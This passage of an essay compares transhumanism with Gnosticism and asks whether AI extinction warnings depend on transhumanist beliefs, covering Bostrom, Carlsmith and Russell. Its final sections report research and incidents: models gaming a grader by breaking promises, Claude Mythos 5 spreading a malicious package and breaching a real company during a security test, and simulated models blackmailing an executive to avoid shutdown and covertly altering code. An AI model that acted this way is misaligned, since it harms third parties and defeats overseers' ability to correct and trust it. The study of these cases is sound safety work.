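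Materialism is a bigger obstacle to the comparison. Gnostics believed in a spirit that came from outside the world, but Roux and Minsky think that the mind is something matter does. *Anthropologie chrétienne et transhumanisme* lists materialism and hedonism among the philosophies transhumanists adopt, and both are far from Gnosticism. Even "meat machine" is a materialist's phrase, since it implies that the skull contains nothing but meat. Rey replies that a person who calls thought a purely material process is so extreme an idealist that he no longer notices it, and that he wants the mind to control even its own origin. On this view, people are dualists whether or not they believe in a separate soul, so no statement by a transhumanist could count against the comparison.

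Rey could make the point better by looking at how some transhumanists define a person. Krueger traces their definition to Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who described a human being as a message and speculated in 1950 about transmitting one. If a person is a pattern of information that can leave the brain and run elsewhere, the pattern begins to look like a soul. Burdett and Leung (2023) criticise transhumanist ideas of information and propose an alternative meant to take better account of the physical world. A materialist can answer that a pattern always needs something physical to carry it, even if it can move from one carrier to another, as a tune can be copied from a record to a disc. An uploaded mind would still depend on a computer and a power station, whereas the Gnostic spirit leaves the material world behind.

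### Prophecies and forecasts

Hottois rejected religious readings of transhumanism, arguing that the improvement it seeks has no final state, and so no paradise at the end of history. Deprez was not convinced, and asked how Kurzweil's prediction of an immortal "human 2.0" in 2045 and Bostrom's warning of extinction differ from religious prophecy.

Events can refute a transhumanist forecast that gives a date and a mechanism. Moravec, for example, expected the transfer of minds into computers to be available in 2018, and he was wrong. Religious groups also set dates, so a better way to tell the two apart is to look at what people do when the date has passed. The followers of the American preacher William Miller expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844. When he did not appear, some of them concluded that the event had taken place in heaven, where nobody could check. In 2010 Kurzweil reviewed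 the predictions he had made for 2009 and declared 86 per cent of them correct. Three years later Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute asked volunteers to grade a sample, and they found fewer than half to be true. Kurzweil had graded himself generously, but outsiders could check his predictions.

Worship is also rare among transhumanists, though Tipler identifies the end point of his cosmic history with God, and the engineer Anthony Levandowski registered a church, Way of the Future, to worship a godhead based on artificial intelligence. He closed it at the end of 2020, then said in 2023 that he was reviving it. Members of the Mormon Transhumanist Association use transhumanism alongside their existing religion, to think about how people might come to resemble God.

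Scholars disagree about whether transhumanism is a form of gnosis. Płoszczyniec (2023), in *Transhumanizm jako gnoza*, presents it as a "scientistic gnosis" on the basis of texts by Bostrom, Harris, Julian Huxley and Kurzweil. Deprez (2019), in *Le transhumanisme est-il une gnose ?*, notes that critics often call transhumanists Gnostics but seldom explain why. He applies the philosopher Hans Jonas's definition of gnosis to the two transhumanist ideas that seem most Gnostic, the rejection of the body and the Singularity. He finds that transhumanism recalls religion but is hard to classify as a gnosis.

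*Le transhumanisme est-il une gnose ?* ends by suggesting another ancestor, Joachim of Fiore, a twelfth-century abbot who divided history into the ages of the Father, the Son and the Holy Spirit. Joachim expected the third age to come on earth, as the culmination of history. Transhumanists hope for something closer to this than to an escape from the world. The main difference is that Joachim expected God to bring about the new age. Voegelin had begun his account of modern Gnosticism with Joachim.

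### When a comparison explains something

Transhumanism could resemble Gnosticism by accident, without anyone having passed the ideas on. Krueger observes that his four authors never express sympathy for Gnostic traditions. There is a clearer line of descent from Teilhard, who was a Jesuit, not a Gnostic. Julian Huxley, who did much to spread the word "transhumanism", was Teilhard's friend and introduced the English edition of his main book. Tipler took the name "Omega Point" from Teilhard.

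A comparison is also more useful if it predicts something we would not otherwise expect. Rey predicts, almost in passing, that the more people dream of abolishing every limit, the more unbearable they will find the limits they do meet. He mentions Tolstoy's *The Death of Ivan Ilyich*, whose hero is unprepared to die. If Rey is right, people who have paid to have their bodies frozen should face a fatal illness with more terror than other nonreligious patients of the same age. But they might be calmer, because they think they have a chance of being revived. Doctors or psychologists could find out by asking them.

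## How the essayists read warnings of human extinction

Some transhumanists have their bodies frozen in the hope of surviving as individuals. Rey thinks the movement now also attracts people who fear for the whole species. In the lecture that the Institut Diderot published, he says transhumanists make their splendid promises against a background of existential threat, and he takes his main evidence from Nick Bostrom.

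### Technological survivalism

Rey summarises a paper in which Bostrom describes four possible futures for humanity: extinction, endless cycles of growth and collapse, settling at a stable level, or becoming posthuman. Bostrom thinks the cycles and the stable level become less likely the further ahead one looks, so Rey concludes that only extinction and posthumanity remain. Transhumanism then stops being a promise of fulfilment and becomes the only way to escape extinction, which Rey calls "technological survivalism".

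Alexandre Moatti, a historian of science in the audience, asked whether this was just a return of the enthusiasm of 1930s engineers. Rey answered that the ideas were old, but that earlier transhumanists looked forward to the next stage of progress, while today's are looking for a way out of danger. He said that Bostrom makes humanity choose between "transhumanising" and disappearing. Rey added that relying on implants was no more justified than relying on the advice of Piero San Giorgio, a Swiss author of survival manuals.

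Rey has other evidence for this change of mood. The word *cyborg* dates from 1960, when Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline argued in the journal *Astronautics* that it would be more logical to adapt the human body to space than to carry an earthly environment there. Rey suggests that augmentation now serves the same purpose on Earth, which human activity is making less habitable for people with ordinary bodies. Norbert Wiener had similarly written in the 1950s that we have changed our surroundings so radically that we must now change ourselves to live in them. This explains well why someone might find augmentation attractive in a frightening century, but it is less clear that Bostrom was offering it as a means of survival.

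### What Bostrom argues

Bostrom (2009) does describe the four scenarios in *The Future of Humanity*, and he thinks two of them become less likely over time. In one, civilisation repeatedly collapses and recovers. He argues that if each cycle has a 1 per cent chance of ending the pattern, either because people die out or because they break through to something new, the chance that the pattern is still going is about 37 per cent after 100 cycles and less than 1 per cent after 500.

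As an exception, Bostrom notes that the cycles could continue for ever if the chance of a break shrank fast enough. For example, if it were a quarter in the first cycle, a ninth in the second, a sixteenth in the third and so on, the chance that the pattern survives would never fall below a half. But it is hard to think of anything that would make the chance shrink like that.

He thinks a stable level could last longer, because a very solid political system might use surveillance to preserve itself. If people instead chose to stop developing technology, every country and underground group would have to stop, and the decision would have to hold for tens of thousands of years.

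Bostrom's forecast covers a very long time. He allows that one of the scenarios might play out within a few centuries, but his case against the two middle ones depends on looking much further ahead. The forecast doesn't imply anything about what anyone should do this century. A reader could accept every step of the argument and still hope that people will stay much as they are for the next thousand years.

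"Transhumanise" is also the wrong word for the fourth scenario, which, as Bostrom points out, need not involve direct modification of human nature. In this paper, a society counts as posthuman if it meets just one of several conditions, such as having more than a trillion people, a life expectancy above 500 years, or very little psychological suffering, so a trillion ordinary mortals living on many planets would qualify. Bostrom doesn't assume that a posthuman society would be better off. He writes "technological development" instead of "progress" because progress implies improvement, and he notes in a graph caption that "up" is not necessarily "better".

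He also does not present posthumanity as protection against extinction. He says that the greatest extinction risks come from human activity, and that the worst ones this century will come from expected technologies such as engineered viruses and superintelligent machines. So the technologies that could lead to posthumanity, his fourth scenario, are also the most likely causes of extinction, his first. He does mention an argument that a civilisation that survived the creation of superintelligence would be much safer afterwards, because it would have superintelligent foresight to guide it. Rey could fairly have quoted that passage, but it is one consideration among several and comes with a warning about the grave risks of creating superintelligence.

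Rey's ultimatum is closer to what Kevin Warwick and Laurent Alexandre say. Rey cites Warwick, who expects augmented people to leave the rest behind as the chimpanzees of the future, doomed to disappear or to live in reserves. According to Besnier, Alexandre says that we must either board the train of artificial intelligence or stay on the platform and become those chimpanzees. Both men tell people to change or be left behind, but their reason is competition, not the long-run odds of extinction.

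Bostrom argues in a different essay, "Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up", that some posthuman ways of life would be extremely worthwhile and that it could be good for human beings to become posthuman. This is the old promise of fulfilment, which Rey says survivalism has replaced. "Transhumanise or disappear" is therefore Rey's own gloss, which combines a forecast from one text with a preference from another.

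### The disasters people would rather not face

Rey believes that the Singularity comforts people who sense a collapse coming, but he then has to explain why a man as intelligent as Kurzweil overlooks the signs of it. He finds an answer in the investor Peter Thiel, who wrote in 2008 that a fund manager gains nothing from thinking about nuclear war, because afterwards there would be no funds and no fund managers, so he does better to act as if he will live for ever. Rey thinks that everyone who rides the wave of technological growth reasons this way and ignores whatever might stop it.

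Rey admits that some of them do prepare for the worst. The Seasteading Institute, founded in 2008, wants to settle small libertarian communities on floating platforms. Its president, Joe Quirk, calls 2050 a "deadly deadline" because he expects shortages of water, food, fuel, fish, phosphates and land to arrive together. Rey thinks the members mean to watch the collapse from their platforms. He may be right about them, but his theory becomes too easy to confirm, because he can say that people who ignore ecological collapse are in denial and that those who talk about it are planning their escape.

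Bostrom's 2009 paper supports Rey's case better than anything Rey quotes from Kurzweil. In it, Bostrom more or less sets global warming aside. He cites the Stern Review, a report for the British government, which estimated that unchecked warming would do as much harm as a permanent cut of 5 to 20 per cent in consumption per head. World output per head rose by about 860 per cent in the twentieth century, so he concludes that other influences on growth will far outweigh the damage. He also calculates that the world would be almost 50 times richer by 2100 if recent growth continued. This is the habit Rey complains about, because the damage looks small only if one assumes that growth will continue.

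Bostrom is also unfair to *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 report by Dennis Meadows and colleagues on which Rey relies. He says it predicted economic collapse and mass starvation by the 1980s or 1990s. That description fits much better with Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb*, which he mentions in the same sentence. Meadows's team expected growth to reach its limits within about a hundred years, so events have not yet refuted that forecast.

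But a wish to avoid bad news can't explain why people warn of extinction, since an AI that kills everyone is not a comforting substitute for climate disaster. Rey's explanation fits only people like Kurzweil, who look forward to the Singularity. People can also worry about both AI and climate change. Mila (2023), the Quebec AI institute, listed Rachel Bronson among the main signatories of the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. She was then president of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, whose Doomsday Clock has taken climate change into account since 2007.

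### When staying human counts as a disaster

The essayists would find stronger support in Bostrom's older paper, *Existential Risks* (2002), which set out his wide definition of existential risk. The paper sorts existential disasters into four kinds, with names partly inspired by T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending with a whimper.

| Kind | What happens | One of Bostrom's examples |
|---|---|---|
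| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out fairly suddenly | Nuclear war |
| Crunch | Human life continues but can never develop into posthumanity | A world government stops technological progress for good |
| Shriek | Posthumanity arrives, but in a very narrow form | A single uploaded mind takes over and serves only itself |
| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation slowly loses the things we value | Competition drives out everyone who spends effort on unproductive activities |

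In this paper, unlike the later one, *posthumanity* means a society of highly enhanced beings. If people everywhere decided to live for about eighty years each, in peace and good health, with roughly today's technology, and their descendants did the same for as long as the Earth remained habitable, Bostrom would have to count it as a crunch, which is one of his categories of existential disaster. Besnier, who wants us to accept our vulnerability, might call it wisdom. Bostrom's examples of a crunch include a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement that comes to dominate the world and permanently holds back development.

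His definition of extinction should trouble the essayists too, because it covers "Earth-originating intelligent life", which need not be human. Besnier fears that machines could succeed us, but if they did and went on to build a splendid civilisation, the definition might not count this as a disaster.

Bostrom also thinks it would be good to get superintelligence early, because it could help reduce other dangers. In a footnote, he considers the view that a good posthuman future should include a large share of the people now alive. On that view, the world's 150,000 daily deaths are part of a disaster already under way. He doesn't commit to this view, but few people outside the transhumanist movement would have thought of it.

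So the essayists are right about the original concept of existential risk. Bostrom's first definition included the loss of a future that only a transhumanist would be sure to want. Anyone who uses the term in his sense needs to say whether a permanently human future would be a catastrophe, and why.

Yet Bostrom considers the crunch much less probable than a bang and says that it should not play a dominant role in our thinking. His list of possible bangs, roughly in order of probability, begins with the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we live, and a badly programmed superintelligence. He thinks a conventional war against robots is extremely unlikely, and warns that people overrate the disasters that make good stories.

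In Bostrom's example of a badly programmed superintelligence, we tell the machine to solve a mathematical problem. It obeys by turning all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, which kills the person who asked the question. That person dies whether or not he hoped to become posthuman. A reader who removes the crunch from Bostrom's list and disagrees with him about what makes a future good still has to deal with this case.

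### The public warnings of 2023

The two best-known public warnings about AI contain little of Bostrom's philosophy. One of them, a letter of March 2023, asked laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Kahn reported in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (2023) that more than 1,100 people had signed it by 29 March. The same day, Manila Bulletin's *Musk and experts call for halt in 'giant AI experiments'* (2023) quoted the letter's claim that such systems can pose "profound risks to society and humanity".

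The signatories asked whether we should let machines flood our information channels with propaganda, and whether we should automate away all jobs, including the fulfilling ones. They also asked whether we should develop nonhuman minds that might replace us and risk losing control of our civilisation. They said that unelected technology leaders must not make these decisions. The parts about jobs and unelected leaders closely resemble Sadin's own arguments. He would probably have liked the letter's ending less, because there the signatories promise humanity a flourishing future with AI once the systems are safe.

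On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement consisting of a single 22-word sentence. Its signatories ask the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Le Progrès Égyptien named three of them: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of the field. The statement doesn't mention enhancement, the Singularity or humanity's long-term potential. Someone who rejects every form of augmentation could sign it, and so could Rey if he thought the danger real.

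The sentence is so brief, though, that it gives no reason to expect extinction, and readers who know nothing else about the subject can only judge it by who signed it. Two of the three men named above were running companies that sold the technology.

### Fear as advertising

The French journalist Thibault Prévost wrote *Les prophètes de l'IA* (2024) to explain why, in the words of its subtitle, Silicon Valley is selling us the apocalypse. He argues that when the heads of AI companies predict doom, they advertise the power of their products and present themselves as the people who can keep us safe. He says they also draw attention away from harm the industry is already doing, for example to badly paid workers and the environment.

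The conduct of some signatories supported his argument. Musk had registered his own AI company, xAI, in the same month as the letter, and Mollman (2023) reported in *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause* that he never expected anyone to agree to the pause. Altman's company went on building larger models after he signed the extinction statement, and in June 2023 *TIME* revealed that the company had lobbied the European Union to soften the AI Act. Signing did little to constrain either man. But Mollman also reported that Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, would not commit himself to the pause, which is harder to explain if warnings about AI are a form of advertising.

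In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, of the University of Zurich, published three experiments that bear on the claim about distraction. Some of the 10,800 participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat. These headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which still concerned them more. This is good evidence against the idea that warnings of extinction stop people worrying about other harms. The experiments didn't measure how ministers and journalists divide their time, so Prévost could still be right about them.

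A more recent episode is hard to explain as advertising. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 110 million views. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, publicly supported him. Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within ten years at more than 10 per cent and said the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Anthropic was then weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. Some readers saw Hubinger's post as a disastrous blunder, and others saw it as calculated fear marketing.

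The warnings would be strange marketing, because investors who may like to hear that a product is powerful don't usually like to hear from a senior employee that nobody knows how to control it. If Anthropic had kept quiet before the listing, critics could have accused it of hiding the danger to protect the share price. The theory that the warnings are sales talk needs a prediction that could fail. For instance, if they are, we would expect companies to issue more warnings while raising money and fewer when legislators propose binding rules that would burden them. Anyone could check this by comparing the dates of the warnings, the fundraising and the proposed rules.

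Bostrom raised a milder suspicion about his own field in the 2009 paper. He noted that scholars who consider the threats to human survival severe are more likely to write books about them, so the literature may make extinction look more likely than it is. This bias can come from honest writers as well as salesmen, which is a good reason to read the arguments rather than count how many authors make them.

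### Sadin on a world without people

Comments by Sadin on the pause letter or the extinction statement are hard to find, so he may not share Rey's reading or Prévost's. He does write about the end of the human world in his own way. *Le Désert de nous-mêmes* has a chapter called "L'Anhumanité", and an interviewer asked him whether the word meant a world that excludes human beings.

He told Libération in October 2025 that he expected AI to displace literary translators, dubbing actors, photographers, graphic designers and composers, among others. He thinks each of us will end up generating stories, series and music to suit our own tastes. Art would then lose its meaning for him, because he understands it as an interest in someone else's singular way of seeing.

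Everyone in this future is still alive, but people no longer need one another, and Sadin evidently regards this as a catastrophe. Some AI safety researchers have reached a similar conclusion by different reasoning. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation. If AI took over most work, cultural production and decisions, that dependence would weaken, and people could lose control of their future without any machine rebelling. Kulveit's team calls this an existential risk, a term Sadin might dislike, though he would recognise the process they describe.

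### Engineers who want to be surprised

Besnier reads the Singularity as a surrender. At the end of his lecture, he says that for transhumanists this great break no longer depends on us, because we are already caught in a movement where we lose control and can't predict what follows. He borrows a contrast from Jean-Pierre Dupuy between Descartes, who sought mastery, and today's engineer, who follows a principle of non-mastery (*immaîtrise*) because he wants the things he makes to surprise him. Dupuy calls this engineer a sorcerer's apprentice by vocation, not out of weakness.

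This describes part of AI research very well. In 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the board game Go against the champion Lee Sedol. Its thirty-seventh move in the second game astonished the professional players watching and delighted its makers. If AlphaGo had played only moves its makers could foresee, it would have been no better at Go than they were.

The makers of AlphaGo wanted to be surprised by its moves, but not by its aim, which was always to win. People who worry about losing control of AI fear unexpected aims. Besnier doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of surprise, so he attributes a wish to lose control to anyone who expects that we might. The people who asked for a pause in 2023 plainly had no such wish. They must also have thought that the outcome still depended on us, or they would have had no reason to ask.

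Not all transhumanists take the Singularity on faith. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom treats it as a hypothesis. A machine that improves itself will probably make the easiest improvements first, so runaway growth requires its intelligence to increase faster than the difficulty of the next improvement. He also doubts Kurzweil's argument from computer chips, because the world economy, which reflects every useful invention and not just the most exciting ones, takes about twenty years to double.

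In *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* ("For an Enlightened Catastrophism", 2002), Dupuy argues that people often know a disaster is coming and still do nothing, because they don't believe what they know. He proposes that we think of the disaster as our fixed destiny so that we find the will to prevent it. Dupuy is also a critic of transhumanism, which shows that a philosopher can fear the worst from technology without wanting to become posthuman.

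Besnier came close to such a fear in the discussion after his lecture, when Michel Hannoun, the doctor with the hip prosthesis, asked who would make the parts for augmented people. Besnier answered that he sometimes worked with researchers at the French defence procurement agency. Seven or eight years earlier, he said, they had all assumed that a drone was a machine that a soldier controlled remotely, but now some drones acted on their own initiative. He granted that somebody had written the program that lets the drone decide whether to fire a missile, but said that people still felt they were losing control, and that this demoralised some soldiers. He added that it was "not completely implausible" that machines might one day make machines.

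This report about weapons comes from people who work on them, and nobody in it is waiting for salvation. It also raises the question, which Besnier doesn't pursue, of whether people are losing control or only feel that they are. A drone that chooses its own target may still be doing what its programmers intended. The problem is different if training has given it an aim they neither intended nor noticed.

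Neither Besnier nor Rey discusses this problem, known as misalignment, in these two lectures. Their subject was transhumanism, so they didn't have to. But both bring up superintelligence and the Singularity, and explain why people might be drawn to such ideas without mentioning any technical reason to fear them. Rey built his case on Bostrom, who had given such a reason 17 years before Rey's lecture, when he described the machine that kills the person who set it a mathematical problem.

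## Do AI safety arguments depend on transhumanist beliefs?

Other researchers have since turned Bostrom's short illustration of the machine and the mathematical problem into an argument with separate steps. A critic can check whether someone without transhumanist beliefs could accept each step.

### The argument in four premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy, sets out the most careful version. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, made a similar case for general readers in *Human Compatible* (2019). The second *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio and more than a hundred other experts published in February 2026 with the backing of some thirty governments, discusses the same danger as "loss of control". The argument they share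 has four premises:

1. Developers may build AI systems that plan and act better than people in the fields that give people power, such as science, business, politics and hacking.
2. Training does not reliably give a system the aims its developers intended.
3. Many different aims would give such a system a reason to gain power or avoid correction.
4. Competition will lead companies and governments to deploy such systems anyway.

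If all four are true, people could lose control of these systems, and might never get it back.

Carlsmith defines the main terms modestly. A system plans if it uses a model of the world to choose actions that lead towards an objective, as AlphaGo does when it plays Go. It is also *strategically aware* if its model is broad enough to predict what would happen if it gained computing power or stopped people from switching it off. AlphaGo is not strategically aware because its model covers only the board. Carlsmith does not require the system to have one fixed goal, to rewrite itself or to plan all the time.

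Russell illustrates the third premise with a robot told to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even though nobody gave it an instinct for self-preservation. For Carlsmith, this separates AI from other dangerous technologies. Fallout from a nuclear accident is hard to clean up, but it doesn't work against the people cleaning it up.

Carlsmith splits the argument into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones are true. He puts the chance that such systems become possible and affordable by 2070 at 65 per cent, and the chance of strong incentives to build them at 80 per cent. He gives a 40 per cent chance that safe systems will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive, and a 65 per cent chance that some of the unsafe ones will seek power in very damaging ways. He puts the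 chance that this permanently disempowers nearly everyone at 40 per cent, and the chance that such an outcome would be an existential catastrophe at 95 per cent. Multiplying these gives about 5 per cent. A year later he had raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent.

He calls these numbers subjective and highly unstable. Only the last one depends on what makes humanity's long-term future valuable, and leaving it out raises the result from 5.1 to 5.4 per cent. Nearly all the uncertainty therefore concerns what machines and people will do.

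### What each premise needs

None of the premises involves copying a mind into a computer, since developers train these systems on text and tasks. A system can also avoid being switched off without having immortality as a goal. Russell's robot needs to stay on only until it has fetched the coffee.

Russell uses a thought experiment to argue that a program's danger doesn't depend on whether it is conscious. If an expert reads a program's code and concludes that running it would destroy humanity, learning that the program will also be conscious doesn't change the prediction, because what matters is what the program can do. Besnier may be right that a chatbot doesn't mean what it says, but a program can carry out a plan successfully without meaning anything by it. Carlsmith thinks sophisticated AI systems might deserve moral concern, but he treats this only as a further reason for caution.

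Carlsmith comes closest to the attitude Rey dislikes when he compares brains with computers. He notes that neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second while a chip can run through two billion cycles, and that a brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts. Rey could fairly say that this treats the brain as hardware, but Carlsmith uses the comparison only to suggest that machines might one day surpass us. That suggestion implies no contempt for the brain, and measurements of what machines do can support it without any theory of the brain.

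Russell and Carlsmith also use the comparison with apes that Warwick and Alexandre make, but to urge people to slow down rather than hurry. Russell writes of a "gorilla problem", meaning that the survival of gorillas now depends on a cleverer species, and Carlsmith remarks that chimpanzees, if they had the choice, should be careful about building humans. Carlsmith admits that the comparison proves little. Chimpanzees are cleverer than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans evolved, whereas people can steer how they train AI.

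Russell even rejects a remedy transhumanists propose. Musk has argued that people should connect their brains to computers to keep up with AI. Russell answers that if people need brain surgery merely to survive their own technology, they have probably made a mistake.

The table applies the test to the four premises and to the judgement that losing control would be a catastrophe.

| Claim | Uploading or immortality? | Conscious machines? | Contempt for the body? | A valuable posthuman future? |
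|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI may plan and act better than people | No. Developers train programs and copy nobody's brain | No. Good performance is enough | No. The claim compares results | No. One can expect this and dread it |
| Training may produce the wrong aims | No. A program in a boat-racing game went wrong this way | No. An aim here is whatever the system's behaviour steers towards | No. Bodies play no part | No. The standard is what developers or users wanted |
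| Many aims favour power and resisting correction | No. The robot only has to last until it fetches the coffee | No. Planning is enough, without fear or desire | No. Money and computers are useful for most tasks | No. The reasoning holds for trivial aims too |
| Competition leads to deployment | No. Profit and rivalry are enough | No. Buyers pay for useful work | No. The motives are commercial and military | No. Some developers hope for one, but they would compete without it |
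| Losing control would be a catastrophe | No. Mortal people also want to live and govern themselves | No. The harm falls on people | No. People with bodies have the most to lose | Partly. It adds weight, but people have other reasons to object |

The last cell is less clear because Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, much as Bostrom did in 2002. He also does not assume that humans should always keep power, and objects only to their losing it to systems that have escaped their control. His position allows a voluntary handover, which Besnier would oppose. But someone who thinks a handover would always be wrong has at least as much reason as Carlsmith to fear an involuntary one.

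The premises contain assumptions that a critic could dispute without mentioning transhumanism. One is that a machine has objectives and a separate model of the world. Carlsmith lists the muddiness of such concepts among the most likely ways his argument might mislead. Rey's doubt that energy and raw materials will stay cheap is an objection to the first premise. Sadin should find the fourth easy to accept, since he too describes governments that adopt a technology for fear of falling behind.

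### How much weight extinction gets

Transhumanist ideas, combined with *longtermism*, do influence how bad extinction seems compared with other disasters. Longtermism is the view that the effects of our acts on the far future matter greatly, or most, in deciding what to do. Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" (2003) shows how large this influence can be.

Bostrom considers the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, which he takes to have about 10<sup>13</sup> stars. If each star could support 10<sup>10</sup> people, a little more than today's population, the supercluster could hold 10<sup>23</sup> people at once. If each person lived a hundred years, there would be about 10<sup>21</sup> lives for every year of settlement, or 10<sup>30</sup> over a billion years. Reducing extinction risk by one percentage point would then save 10<sup>28</sup> lives on average, as many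 as would be lost by delaying settlement ten million years. Bostrom concludes that someone who wants as many good lives as possible should care far more about safety than about speed.

These are ordinary biological people living in unusual places. Bostrom also works out a version in which the stars power computers that run simulated minds, which allows 10<sup>38</sup> lives a century. This version does need uploading or something like it, because Bostrom counts a running program as a life.

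If we count only the roughly 8.3 billion people alive today, the same percentage point amounts to 83 million lives. About 62 million people die each year from all causes, so this equals around 16 months of deaths worldwide, or about 70 years of road deaths. That is more than enough to justify serious precautions, without counting future lives in distant galaxies.

The two results differ by a factor of about 10<sup>20</sup>, which matters most when probabilities are tiny. Suppose a project would lower the risk of extinction by one part in a billion billion. By Bostrom's count it would save a trillion lives, but if only living people count, it would almost certainly save nobody. The larger count also makes extinction much worse than a disaster that kills 99 per cent of humanity, provided the survivors can rebuild. If only living people count, the two disasters are nearly equally bad, with 8.3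 and 8.2 billion deaths. A critic who finds longtermist arithmetic absurd can therefore reject arguments that rely on tiny probabilities or on the special status of extinction, but still has to answer anyone who puts the danger at 1 or 5 per cent.

If only living people count, the deaths that a delay would allow also matter more, and believing in longer lives becomes a reason for less caution. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of all deaths, a year's delay would mean about 6 million more deaths, and cutting the risk by one percentage point would justify waiting about 13 years. If AI would end death altogether, the same reduction would justify waiting only 16 months. Bostrom noted in 2003 that anyone who cares only about existing people, and expects technology to extend their lives enormously, has a strong reason to hurry. In a 2026 paper on the best time to build superintelligence, he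 compares the decision to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. People who accept that they will die have less to gain from superintelligence, so they may well be more cautious.

### Models that please the grader

Whether the premises are true is a separate question, and until recently there was little evidence for them. Rose Hadshar's survey for a general audience, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), found many cases of AI systems exploiting badly specified goals but no public example of one seeking power against its developers' wishes.

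The best new experiment on the second premise is in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). During training, an automated *grader* scores what the model produces. A model may learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it believes the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, these two kinds of model look identical.

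To separate them, researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what the model had learned about the grader. They made two copies of a late training version of OpenAI's model o3. They trained one on thousands of invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing a task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other on documents that reversed the two preferences. Both copies then had to choose, in a programming job, between keeping a promise to a supervisor and completing the task.

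The copy that had learned that the grader rewards finishing broke its promise 87 per cent of the time, and the other copy 9 per cent. With a version of o3 from earlier in the same training run, the rates were 40 and 24 per cent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points as training continued. Training a second model, the openly available gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised a similar measure from 33 to 86 points.

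The team first tested the method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leaders. In a set of short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom the model had been trained to please every time. But the versions of o3 had received no safety training, so they were not the ones customers used. Nearly all the tests involved programming, and the upward trend was stronger in some than in others. The results show that training for capability can give a model the wrong aim, but not how much of that aim remains in a finished product.

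In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, posting as evhub (2025), called most current language models "pretty well aligned" but said he remained very worried about future ones. He thought it would be a close call whether to prefer the considered values of one Claude model or those of an average person. Besnier would find that remark alarming, and it shows that some safety researchers can calmly contemplate AI successors to humanity. However, Hubinger's worry about training doesn't depend on that comparison.

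### Break-ins during security tests

Accidents during testing provided evidence from outside the laboratory in the summer of 2026. In July, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations during tests. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had announced that several of its models had broken out of a test environment. By September, Anthropic had found a fourth incident and published a longer assessment.

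In each test, Claude had to find a hidden piece of text on a target machine in a fictional scenario. The instructions said it had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the environment, so Claude did have access. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic puts on its public products.

In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 looked for money to pay for a phone number, which it needed to open an email account. When that failed, it found another way to register and uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a real security company's database.

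Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's researchers tested this by restarting the model from points within the episode and changing the evidence it saw. When there were clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mentioned possible harm more often but acted almost the same. It stopped only when the researchers gave it unmistakable proof. In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures. Two months later, it judged that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way to justify continuing, and had pursued their task recklessly.

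These incidents support the second premise, since nobody wanted a security test to spread malicious software. They also illustrate half of the third, because the model sought money, accounts and access only as means to a piece of text. The findings are more reassuring about the other half, avoiding correction. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination between models and no goal beyond the exercise. An unreleased research model stopped its attack once it identified the target as real, although it continued in most of the re-runs.

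The evidence that models resist correction still comes mainly from simulations. In 2025 Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave models from several companies control of a fictional firm's email. The emails showed that an executive planned to shut the model down and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose him in 96 per cent of the runs. The researchers had deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid being shut down, so that figure doesn't measure how often this would happen in a real office. In a follow-up, also based on simulations, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe agents that secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud or mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later.

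Anthropic also tested newer models in a copy of the Mythos 5 scenario. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, but Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so only about 30 per cent of the time. The company thinks more alignment training may explain part of the improvement. It warns that the newer models were right when they said the copy was a simulation.

### Why METR thought the risk was low

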